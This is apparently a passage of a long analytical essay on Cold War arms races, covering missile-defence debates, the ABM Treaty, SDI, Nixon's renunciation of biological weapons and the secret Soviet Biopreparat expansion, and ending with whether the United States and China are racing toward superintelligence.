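That June, Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and brought McNamara to argue against missile defences. The official American record, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, shows that McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons over lunch. Kosygin had already told Johnson that offensive weapons were much more of the problem. *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) quotes another remark he made that year, that a defence is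 "intended not for killing people but for saving human lives".

Kosygin's objection was sensible, although the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes him as "bemused". McNamara was asking him to leave Soviet cities open to attack so that both countries would be safer. The Soviet Union also had far fewer ICBMs than the United States in mid-1967, and a country behind in missiles has good reason to keep its defences until the other side agrees to limit missiles too.

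The American government then weakened its own argument. On 18 September 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a "thin" defence against a future Chinese attack, and in the same speech warned that a heavy defence would make the Soviet Union build more missiles. Von Hippel attributes the decision to pressure from Republicans, who said that the Soviet Union was ahead in missile defence. Soviet officials who had listened to McNamara in June could reasonably have doubted that he meant what he said.

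### Private meetings between scientists

Soviet and American scientists had been discussing arms control at the Pugwash conferences since 1957. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) calls these the first modern "Track 2" meetings, where people discuss policy as individuals and not for their governments. Some of the scientists also advised their governments. From 1964 a smaller Soviet-American group met separately. The Harvard chemist Paul Doty organised it with Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

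Soviet scientists at first rejected the American argument against missile defences, but many of them later accepted it. They could then explain it to their own officials, who needed technical help. In August 1967 a Soviet diplomat told an American that his government had debated the subject at length, and that opponents of an agreement kept raising technical points that a diplomat could not dispute (National Security Archive, 1967). He also thought McNamara had spoken in front of too many people at Glassboro, and had been much more convincing in a private talk with him. This is good evidence that Soviet policy was still undecided, and that people who understood the technology and could talk in private might influence it.

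The evidence does not establish that scientists helped to hold back the race. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has argued that Pugwash scientists significantly influenced the Soviet position. Rani examines his evidence in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* and calls the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a big win for private diplomacy. But Rani also thinks it equally likely that Soviet leaders would have agreed to limits whether or not anyone had convinced them that defences were destabilising. These two judgments are in tension, but they are compatible if "big win" means a fair chance that the scientists made a large difference, which seems about right.

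Millionshchikov drafted a report for the Academy that credited the treaty and other agreements to the informal talks. He was well placed to know, but according to H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians, he was trying to justify continued government support for the Soviet Pugwash group, so he was likely to overstate the talks' influence. Privacy let participants speak freely at the conferences, but Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, notes that it also makes the conferences hard to study.

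### Bethe, Garwin and the suburbs

In November 1967, the US Army made Sentinel much easier to oppose by naming the first ten areas it would survey for sites, eight of them near major cities. The system's long-range interceptors carried nuclear warheads about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *Stopping Sentinel* describes how Newell Mack, a graduate student in Seattle, learned that one site might lie inside the city limits and wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe for an explanation.

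In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, both senior government advisers, published an article in *Scientific American* on how an attacker could defeat such a system. A country able to build intercontinental missiles could also equip them with decoys, or blind the radars that guided the interceptors. Near Chicago, scientists from Argonne National Laboratory gave lectures, talked to reporters and supplied local activists with fact sheets. When Pentagon officials arrived to explain Sentinel, they met an angry and well-informed audience.

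In March 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would mainly protect American missiles. The first two sites were in North Dakota and Montana. Melvin Laird, his Secretary of Defense, told senators that Sentinel had been "potentially provocative" because it could have grown into a defence of cities. Laird was using the scientists' own reasoning, although it was also a more dignified reason to give than protests in the suburbs.

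That July, Garwin wrote to every senator to oppose Safeguard as well. He said it would do very little to help American missiles survive an attack, and called on other scientists and engineers to speak out. According to *Advice and Dissent*, officials had been publicly misrepresenting confidential scientific advice on both systems, and the public could not check what they said unless advisers spoke for themselves. In August the Senate split evenly, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote for Safeguard.

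Historians now dispute how far Bethe and Garwin opposed missile defence. Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, argues in his book *Strange Stability* that the leading arms-control scientists "wore a progressive face" while protecting the military establishment (Harvard Gazette, 2025, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*). Matias (2026) summarises Wilson as saying that Bethe and Garwin first submitted a draft that supported the system, that the magazine's editors turned it into a critique, and that both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

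Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, objects that Garwin hid nothing about his government work, since he told the senators plainly in his letter that he had contributed to the ideas behind Safeguard. Bernstein also doubts that Garwin consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952, but he accepts that the 1968 article may have left room for a light defence. The government has closed Bethe's papers, so other historians cannot check several of the main documents Wilson used from them.

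The dispute over the editing matters more for Bethe and Garwin's reputations than for their influence, because members of Congress read the published article, not the draft. If Wilson is right, the magazine's editors deserve some of the credit that the two men usually get.

### The treaty and its causes

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one for its capital and one for a group of missiles. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site with 100 interceptors, while each side's arsenal was growing toward 10,000 long-range warheads. The American site in North Dakota operated only from October 1975 to February 1976, when Congress stopped paying for it.

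Cost and weak technology, the most obvious alternative explanations, are probably why neither country built a full national defence, but they cannot explain the treaty by themselves. Johnson's advisers told him in 1967 that no effective defence was feasible, and he ordered a missile defence anyway. A government can keep buying a poor defence for years if its voters want protection and its rival seems to have some.

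Local protest did more than the scientists to stop Sentinel in its original form. If the Army had first chosen remote sites, far fewer people would have cared about decoys and radars. Safeguard's first sites were far from the big cities, but half the Senate still voted against it. By then some senators distrusted the Pentagon because of Vietnam, and others had heard the scientists testify. Von Hippel thinks Nixon's officials saw how weak their support was and decided to trade the system away in negotiations.

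They could do so only because Soviet leaders also wanted an agreement. Rani argues that the scientists had an opening because their advice fitted what those leaders already favoured for other reasons. Without Pugwash and the study group, the two governments might well have signed an agreement anyway, but perhaps later or with looser limits on defences. That is still substantial influence for people without power, and it counts against the stronger forms of the thesis that only decision-makers can affect decisions. The scientists had spent years trying to persuade the Soviet side before formal talks began, whereas Bohr in 1944 could not even get an approach made to Moscow.

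### Missiles with several warheads

The scientists were much less successful at holding back multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The United States developed them largely to overwhelm the defences that it expected the Soviet Union to build. Wiesner had predicted this kind of overbuilding in 1967. The MIRVs remained even after the treaty ruled out most of the expected defences.

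The earlier example shows why this was dangerous. The country put four warheads on each of its 300 missiles to make sure that 100 warheads would get through a defence. After a treaty bans the defence, the country still has 1,200 warheads, which its rival may see as enough to destroy hundreds of missiles on the ground. Each side then has a new reason to fear a surprise attack.

In 1971 George Rathjens, an arms-control specialist, predicted that the right ABM agreement would greatly reduce the incentive to deploy MIRVs. Governments kept them anyway, partly because the projects had momentum and partly because MIRVs were useful for attacking an enemy's missiles. A companion agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

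Trachtenberg and colleagues use this history to attack the whole theory of action and reaction. Soviet offensive forces grew faster after the United States cut back its defences and then gave them up, although critics of missile defence had said that the Soviet Union would stop adding missiles if the United States held back. In a talk introducing the study, Payne (2021) cites the Soviet general Nikolai Detinov, who said that the treaty had freed resources for the next generation of missiles with multiple warheads. Trachtenberg and colleagues also quote Harold Brown, a later Secretary of Defense: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

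This is a strong objection to the hope that restraint in defences would by itself bring restraint in missiles. Several prominent scientists had promised that it would, and they were wrong. Wohlstetter's finding that American officials usually forecast too few Soviet missiles in the 1960s also supports this objection.

The growth of the Soviet force after 1972 is a weaker objection to the claim that defences cause extra missiles. The Soviet Union had other reasons to build, including a wish to catch up with the United States and an arms industry that wanted steady work, so removing one reason would not stop the programme. Nor can we tell from that growth how large the force would have become if it had also faced a national American defence. The United States developed MIRVs in response to Soviet defences, which is one of the clearest cases of a defence provoking an offensive response. Trachtenberg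 and colleagues accept that the two sides influenced each other, and mainly deny that the United States drove the process.

Detinov's remark even supports a modest case for the treaty. If the treaty freed money that would have gone to defences, it held back competition in defences, but the Soviet Union spent the savings on missiles.

### The Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". He hoped that satellites, lasers and interceptors would one day make nuclear missiles useless. Soviet leaders accused him of trying to take away their ability to retaliate.

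In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior defence-industry adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Soon after Reagan's speech, the Soviet government set up a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. It concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Velikhov and his colleagues also ran a public study group, which worked closely with American scientists and published similar conclusions.

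These findings did not stop the Soviet defence industry from proposing its own version of SDI. The internal reports may even have helped it, because they called for more research on beam weapons. In July 1985 the government approved two large programmes of defensive and space weapons. After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, at which Reagan refused to limit SDI, it asked for ways to defeat an American system instead. The main differences were these:

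| | Matching programmes, July 1985 | Countermeasures, July 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prepare the technology for a layered defence by 1995 | Get missiles through an American defence, or destroy its satellites |
| Examples | Space lasers, new interceptors around Moscow, space mines | Faster-burning engines, decoys, warheads that manoeuvre, anti-satellite interceptors |
| Technology | Much of it exotic and unproven | Mostly proven and fairly cheap |
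| What happened | Laser work in space stopped in 1987; the Moscow defence continued slowly | The missile measures stayed on paper as contingency plans; some anti-satellite work went on |

Skif, a planned laser in orbit, shows how Soviet priorities changed. Engineers began work on it in 1976, and in 1985 officials ordered them to launch a mock-up quickly. In February 1987 officials cancelled all the weapon-related experiments on board because the experiments might harm the arms talks. The spacecraft took off that May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Podvig thinks this failure probably spared the Soviet Union a diplomatic setback.

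Also in February 1987, Andrei Sakharov, who had recently returned from internal exile, told a forum in Moscow that his government should stop making missile cuts depend on limits to SDI. He thought an attacker could overcome such a defence far more cheaply than the Americans could build it. Two weeks later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, separated the talks on intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over SDI, and in December he and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing those missiles.

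Sakharov's advice was right, but the government was already moving in that direction. The Politburo had asked for countermeasures four months earlier. The scientists probably contributed most through years of less visible, sceptical studies, which had made it easier to believe that cheap countermeasures would work. That belief let Soviet leaders pursue cuts without first winning the argument over SDI. The technical advice had little effect in 1985, however, when leaders had no promising arms talks to weigh against the industry's plans.

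Many Americans credit SDI with ending the Cold War by forcing the Soviet Union into a contest it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, believes it played some role (Potomac Institute, *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*). Podvig finds little evidence that SDI strained the Soviet economy. Most of the Soviet projects were older than SDI, many never got past paper studies, and he sees no sign that they added much to the burden of military spending. He concludes that SDI made arms control harder, because Soviet leaders saw it as an obstacle to cuts they already wanted. His evidence comes largely from one official's papers, but these include records made at the time, showing what the government ordered and when.

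American scientists also campaigned against SDI. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had pledged to refuse its funding, and in 1987 the American Physical Society published a highly critical study of beam weapons. Gronlund, who helped to report on the pledge, says this opposition damaged the programme politically. President Bill Clinton ended it in 1993. The Soviet Union no longer existed by then, which was a stronger reason to end the programme than the scientists' opposition.

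### The American withdrawal of 2002

The ABM Treaty had always allowed research, and Gronlund thinks this eventually undid it. Work on interceptors continued under Clinton, who declined to deploy them in 2000, partly because simple countermeasures could defeat them. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty to build a limited defence against countries with small missile forces, and scientists had no way to stop him.

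Trachtenberg argued at the same symposium as Payne that this was another failure for the theory of action and reaction. Russia did not respond with a build-up, and that same year it signed the Moscow Treaty, which required deep cuts in deployed warheads. He is right about the numbers, but a country can also respond to a defence by redesigning its missiles, over a much longer period. In 1987 Soviet designers began work on Albatros, a missile with a gliding warhead that would fly through the atmosphere to avoid American defences. They tested the glider twice in 1990, before the Soviet Union broke up. Russia tested it again in February 2004 and presented it as part of its response to the new American system.

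## Biological weapons: one side stopped and the other expanded

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. His decision did not depend on the Soviet Union doing the same. Two years later the Soviet leadership secretly approved a huge expansion of its own programme. A few months after that, both countries signed a treaty banning the weapons, but the Soviet Union violated it for the rest of its existence.

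### Nixon's decision

*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the American programme took 25 years to produce weapons that seemed to work, and that Nixon ended it just as it was succeeding. The Vietnam War had made the public more critical of chemical and biological weapons, and Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, expected the criticism to grow. On 30 April 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for a study. In May Kissinger ordered the review that led to Nixon's decision.

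Declassified papers in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001) show that several senior officials were ready to give up the weapons. In October Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, urged Kissinger to accept a scientific panel's recommendation to renounce biological warfare and destroy the stocks. (Twenty years earlier DuBridge had signed the statement against the hydrogen bomb.) By mid-November Laird himself wanted to keep only a research programme, for defence and to guard against technological surprise. Nixon adopted essentially that position, though his order still allowed research on offensive uses where it was needed to design defences.

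Nixon said publicly that the weapons were unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable. The journalist David Hoffman later read several thousand pages on American field tests from the 1960s that suggested the opposite. In *nixon decision of 1969*, an email exchange with the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, Hoffman (2010) asked whether Nixon had known about the tests. The reports may have been too favourable, since their author had worked in the programme and some of the programme's casualty tables were wrong by a factor of ten. But Richard Garwin told Hoffman that the president's scientific advisers had seen all the results. They therefore recommended giving up the weapons despite reports that the weapons worked.

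Meselson thought Nixon would have paid little attention to the tests, and that Nixon believed biological weapons would make the world harder to manage. Michael Guhin, the Kissinger aide who put the decision papers together, also thought Nixon had decided for larger reasons. Their view seems more convincing than the public explanation. Laird's own department had told Nixon the country had little need for the weapons, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little to gain from another way of killing large numbers of people, especially one that poorer countries might copy.

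### Meselson's influence

Meselson had been making a similar case for years. *Meselson Says U.S. Policy Spurs Propagation of Biological Weaponry* (Matthews, 1966) reported his argument that American policy could only encourage other countries to develop such weapons. In 1967 he helped write a letter to President Johnson that 5,000 scientists signed, and in 1969 he sent Kissinger papers on the weapons' risks and limited usefulness.

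Ashton Carter, a former Secretary of Defense, said that Meselson was responsible for the treaty "more than any other person in the world", according to Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018). Meselson claimed much less credit. When The New York Times called him a close friend and neighbour of Kissinger, Meselson (1969) wrote to Kissinger that he did not even know where Kissinger had lived. In *Kissinger*, an email to the historian Niall Ferguson, Meselson (2010) described himself as "on the periphery" of the review. He gave Kissinger much of the credit for making each department argue for and against every option, regardless of its own preference, so that Nixon could choose among all the options, which Truman had been unable to do with the hydrogen bomb.

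Meselson probably strengthened a case that was already winning. He may have had more influence over toxins, the poisons that living things make, which Nixon's first decision had left unsettled. Laird wanted to keep toxins if chemists could make them artificially, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them however they were made. In January 1970, Meselson argued in *What Policy for Toxins?* that the country would lose nothing important by treating toxins as biological weapons. Nixon renounced all toxin weapons the next month.

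Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* overstates Meselson's role when it says that Nixon did this because of him alone. Kissinger's staff had been studying the question since December, and Kissinger made the same recommendation. But Nixon overruled both Laird and the Joint Chiefs, so a good argument from outside the government could have made a real difference.

### The treaty and the secret expansion

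In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone that would ban research and require inspections. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the final text and removed both provisions. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. When the Soviet Union ratified it, Soviet officials declared that their country had no biological weapons.

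The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. Around 1973 it created Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. About 15 per cent of its work was civilian, enough to make the claim believable. Biopreparat and three ministries together ran 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production, and the programme also had a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war seemed likely.

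The number of staff is less certain. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat* gives 30,000 people in Biopreparat and another 10,000 under the Defence Ministry, but only "by some accounts". Most of them did not officially know what the work was for. At one virus institute, 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance to know that it was developing weapons, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a laboratory in Leningrad, said that he took the job in 1974 to do basic research with an unlimited budget and 400 scientists, and discovered the real purpose only later (obituary, The Guardian, 2001). Another senior scientist, Igor Domaradskij, said that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

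### How Ovchinnikov won support

Soviet biology was in a poor state in 1970. Until 1964 the government had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agricultural scientist who rejected genetics, and had forbidden biologists to teach the subject. Most Soviet microbiologists therefore did not understand the molecular biology that was advancing quickly in the West.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious young biochemist, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up. He had risen fast in the Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party, and was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) thinks Ovchinnikov saw that the quickest way to get money for genetics was to promise weapons. Colleagues remembered him saying that the leadership would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and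 you'll get full support."

In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov and three other scientists proposed the idea in a memorandum to the party's Central Committee. They reportedly modelled the memorandum on a physicist's 1938 letter urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons. Pasechnik described the memorandum after he defected, but he had heard about it from friends and never read it. He was sure Ovchinnikov must first have won the support of senior academicians, including Mstislav Keldysh, the Academy president. Keldysh was also the man who had told Bernard Lovell that the Soviet Union was not going to the Moon.

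Ovchinnikov also needed an ally in the armed forces, and he found one in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological weapons programme. Smirnov faced colleagues who thought the programme was ineffective and, with so many nuclear weapons, unnecessary. American officials had much the same doubts, but their president heard them and had a full set of options to choose from. The Soviet party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, left military decisions to the Defence Ministry, and very few people there had clearance to discuss biological weapons at all.

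The old programme would have continued without Ovchinnikov. Someone else might have proposed genetic engineering within a few years, as news of the technique spread, but few biologists had his access to Brezhnev. He probably changed his government's policy more than Meselson changed Nixon's.

### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

*Are you really in a race?* describes the Soviet expansion as at least partly a response to a "bioweapons gap". In this account, Soviet leaders thought the United States was ahead in genetics, assumed that it would break the treaty, and decided to break it too. The United States did lead in genetics, but its lead in weapons had disappeared by 1972, when it finished destroying its stocks.

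Security officers said in briefings at the secret Soviet institutes that the Americans were cheating, but offered no evidence. In 1990 Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defence industry, told Mikhail Gorbachev the same thing. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the American programme had closed. He adds that military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals get money. Many people lower down may have sincerely believed in an American programme because supporters of the Soviet programme needed them to believe in it.

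American intelligence may have made the belief more plausible. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false information about chemical and biological weapons. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was secretly working for the Americans. After Nixon's announcement, some of these messages claimed that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Kissinger's staff and the CIA did not find out until 1971. The dates make an influence possible:

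| Date | American side | Soviet side |
|---|---|---|
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces the weapons; false messages about a secret programme begin | Older programme continues |
| 1970 to early 1971 | False messages continue | Ovchinnikov sends his memorandum |
| Mid-1971 | Officials stop the false messages | The government accepts the idea of a treaty during the year |
| End of 1971 | Destruction of stocks under way or complete | Central Committee approves the expansion |
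| August 1972 | Soviet health minister visits former weapons buildings | He complains that the visit was superficial |

Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg calls the operation incomprehensibly foolish but concludes, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, that it did not affect the decision. None of them had heard of it, and the Central Committee papers he obtained do not mention it. However, those papers date from 1986 to 1992, when officials would have had little reason to discuss messages from fifteen years earlier. The book Leitenberg wrote with Zilinskas is more cautious and says the deception may have reinforced an existing belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The evidence supports no stronger claim, since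 nobody has shown that the operation had any effect.

Wampler suggests that the Soviets were also suspicious because the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. A Senate committee revealed this in 1975, nearly four years after the Soviet decision. The revelation could have made the later briefings more convincing, but it cannot explain why the expansion began.

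The best-documented explanation for the Soviet expansion is that biologists wanted money and found a general who wanted a better programme. Nearly all the former weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential person in winning support, and several said he had no personal interest in weapons. A public decree of 1974 also gave civilian biology the support he had wanted. This evidence is limited because the interviewees mostly worked in Biopreparat and did not know what the top leaders discussed, and the records of the decision are still secret.

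Genetic engineering made the scientists' proposal attractive to generals who were used to copying American technology. The end of the American programme may have added to the proposal's appeal by giving the Soviet Union a chance to get ahead in secret. Zilinskas quotes Brezhnev telling the Politburo in 1971 that the country would use better relations with the West to obtain technology while "massive military programs" continued. If the quotation is accurate, Brezhnev could have approved another such programme without believing that the Americans were cheating.

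### How the secret came out

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. It was the deadliest accident in any Cold War biological weapons programme, and the Soviet government hid the cause. American officials complained six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the complaints were harming the treaty.

Much better evidence came when Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates the defection to October, Zilinskas to March. In May 1990 the American and British governments confronted Moscow in private. Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), the deputy director of Biopreparat, brought the draft reply to Viktor Karpov at the Foreign Ministry. Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

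The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) presents internal papers in which Soviet leaders debated how to maintain the cover-up. Leitenberg says such papers leave no doubt that Gorbachev knew about the programme. Gorbachev denied it repeatedly, although American and British leaders and diplomats raised it as many as fifteen times by July 1991. They did not press him in public because they feared weakening him.

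Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, issued a decree to end the programme, and promised to dismiss the officials who had run it, but never did. Alibek defected that autumn. In September, Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military laboratories, but its negotiators argued about the rules for so long that the talks ended in 1996 with the three main military laboratories still closed.

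Gorbachev and Yeltsin each held the country's highest office, but neither could reliably stop the programme. Military officials lied to both men, who were also facing economic collapse and threats to their own power. This suggests that becoming the decision-maker is not enough to control what a government does. Nixon had an easier task because his defence secretary already agreed with him, but the CIA still did not fully obey Nixon.

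### What the Soviet lead was worth

The case is a clear counterexample to the claim that a rival will stop if you do. The United States destroyed its biological weapons in front of reporters and let Soviet officials see the buildings, but the Soviet Union expanded its own program.

Still, nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done if the Americans had continued. It might have built even more. According to Leitenberg, almost every new line of Soviet research followed work already visible in the American programme before 1969, and Soviet engineers appear to have obtained American bomb designs from reports that the Pentagon had carelessly released. This supports Meselson's 1966 warning that American work would encourage others, even though that work had not started the Soviet programme.

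This case also doesn't support the claim that restraint gives a rival a decisive advantage. After the Soviet Union had spent about twenty years without an American competitor, its stockpile still consisted of older agents without genetic modification. The improved agents were ready only around 1990, when the state was collapsing. The aircraft that would have carried the weapons could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a missile that could reach the rest.

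Because the programme was illegal and secret, Soviet leaders could not use it to deter or threaten anyone. Zilinskas suggests that generals may have wanted the weapons to use against the survivors of a nuclear war, or against China's much larger population. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish who the targets were, or whether the leadership had ever decided.

The Soviet weapons were still a serious danger, especially to Europe and China, which were within range. In a major war, they could have killed enormous numbers of people. But the threat of nuclear retaliation already gave Soviet leaders a strong reason not to attack, and an American biological programme would have added little to it.

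The rule for deciding whether to sprint shows why American restraint was sensible even against a rival that cheated. If American leaders had known for certain that the Soviet Union was expanding, *p* would have been 1. With the earlier values of 0.5 for *q* and 10 for *C*, a sprint would then have been worthwhile only if *L*, the loss from coming second, was above 20. *L* was 100 in the earlier example, but American nuclear weapons made it much smaller here. A country with no other way to deter its rival would lose more by coming second.

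### What inspections might have changed

Leitenberg's main lesson is that a country can cheat on an arms treaty for many years if nobody can check. The best evidence that inspections would have helped comes from the Politburo's discussion of biological weapons in November 1986. Talks on a separate chemical weapons treaty had made Soviet leaders expect foreign inspectors, so they planned to destroy the biological stocks and bomb-filling machines, a step that Nixon's example had not prompted. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat kept postponing the deadline, but officials removed the machines and the stocks between 1989 and 1991.

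The Politburo did not plan to stop the research, which was easier to pass off as work on vaccines. When American and British experts began visiting sites in 1991, their hosts lied to them about what they saw. Even so, the visits, which continued through 1994, confirmed what the two governments already believed. Inspectors in the 1970s might have missed much of the laboratory work, but they would have had a better chance of noticing factories far too large for their supposed civilian purpose.

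Regular visits in both directions might also have made it harder for Soviet officials to claim that the Americans were cheating, since a single tour, like the one in August 1972, was easy to dismiss. But repeated visits would not have removed Ovchinnikov's reasons for wanting money, and the Soviet Union might have refused to sign a treaty that required them. A refusal would at least have warned other governments, which instead had a signed treaty and no way to check whether the Soviet Union was complying.

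In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added monitoring to the convention. President George W. Bush's administration doubted that the monitoring would catch violators and worried that it would expose defensive research and companies' secrets. The Soviet record partly supports that doubt for laboratories, but supports it much less for large factories and bomb-filling lines.

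## Whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

Companies in both countries now say they want to build AGI, and some American companies are also aiming for superintelligence. American politicians and executives often describe this as a race between the two countries. The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. The American government has promised to beat China at AI, but it has also approved sales of advanced chips to China.

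### What the governments say they want

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this to show how firmly some Americans had come to believe in a race. But the commission can only make recommendations to Congress. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* and the historian Niall Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describe official plans with other priorities, covered below.

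| Date | Country | Document | Main aim for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | China | New Generation AI Development Plan | Become a world leader by 2030 |
| 2025 | United States | AI Action Plan | "Global dominance" through wide use of American technology |
| 2025 | China | AI+ Initiative | Spread AI through industry, boost the economy and ease demographic problems; no mention of AGI |
| March 2026 | United States | National AI Legislative Framework | "Global AI dominance", with no new federal regulator |
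| March 2026 | China | 15th Five-Year Plan | Among many other aims, "explore development paths" for AGI |

President Trump's officials have mostly defined victory as market share. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The two countries are competing for customers, but that competition could go on for decades without either one winning.

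Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long seen AI as a tool. Its leaders ask what AI can do for their economic, political and social goals in five years' time. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the line in the Five-Year Plan may commit China to less than the English translation suggests.

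Judging by these documents, neither government had made superintelligence its main goal by the spring of 2026. But published plans are weak evidence on their own. The Soviet Union approved both a plan to land people on the Moon and an expanded biological weapons programme in secret. A serious attempt at superintelligence would be harder to hide than a plan, because it would need large amounts of money, chips and electricity.

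### Money, chips and models

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese companies. Ferguson assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. Transformer contrasts the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI with the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, has raised in total. That comparison slightly understates China's resources, because Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI out of their own profits.

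In May 2026 Anthropic, which was arguing for tighter American limits on chip exports, estimated that the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if the government adopted them. If that is right, and five American companies shared the computing power equally, each would have 2.2 times as much as a Chinese project that pooled all of China's chips. Without pooling, each Chinese developer would have much less.

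Pooling is therefore the clearest sign to look for, but Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power. A state programme does steer companies to build data centres in regions with plentiful renewable energy. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), lists these regions among the new centres of the world's AI industry. But influencing where companies build data centres is very different from ordering rival companies to train one model together.

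China also has some advantages. It generates more electricity than the United States, builds data centres faster and has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. But it cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which come from the Dutch company ASML, so it cannot make the best chips cheaply in large numbers. Zhou reports that many people in the industry think the main limit on AI is shifting from chips to electricity. If they are right, export controls will hold China back less than they used to.

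The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in spending. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked fourth among 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, scored higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding flaws in software. Zhou chose results favorable to Chinese companies, and American companies have released newer models since. Still, these results suggest that Chinese companies are interested in building frontier models and are some months behind American companies, while working with much less hardware.

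### Who promoted the idea of a race

The Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, and two others. The paper traces the American fear of losing an AI race to China's 2017 plan. That year, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch".

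Others in the technology industry also invoked competition with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments to the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

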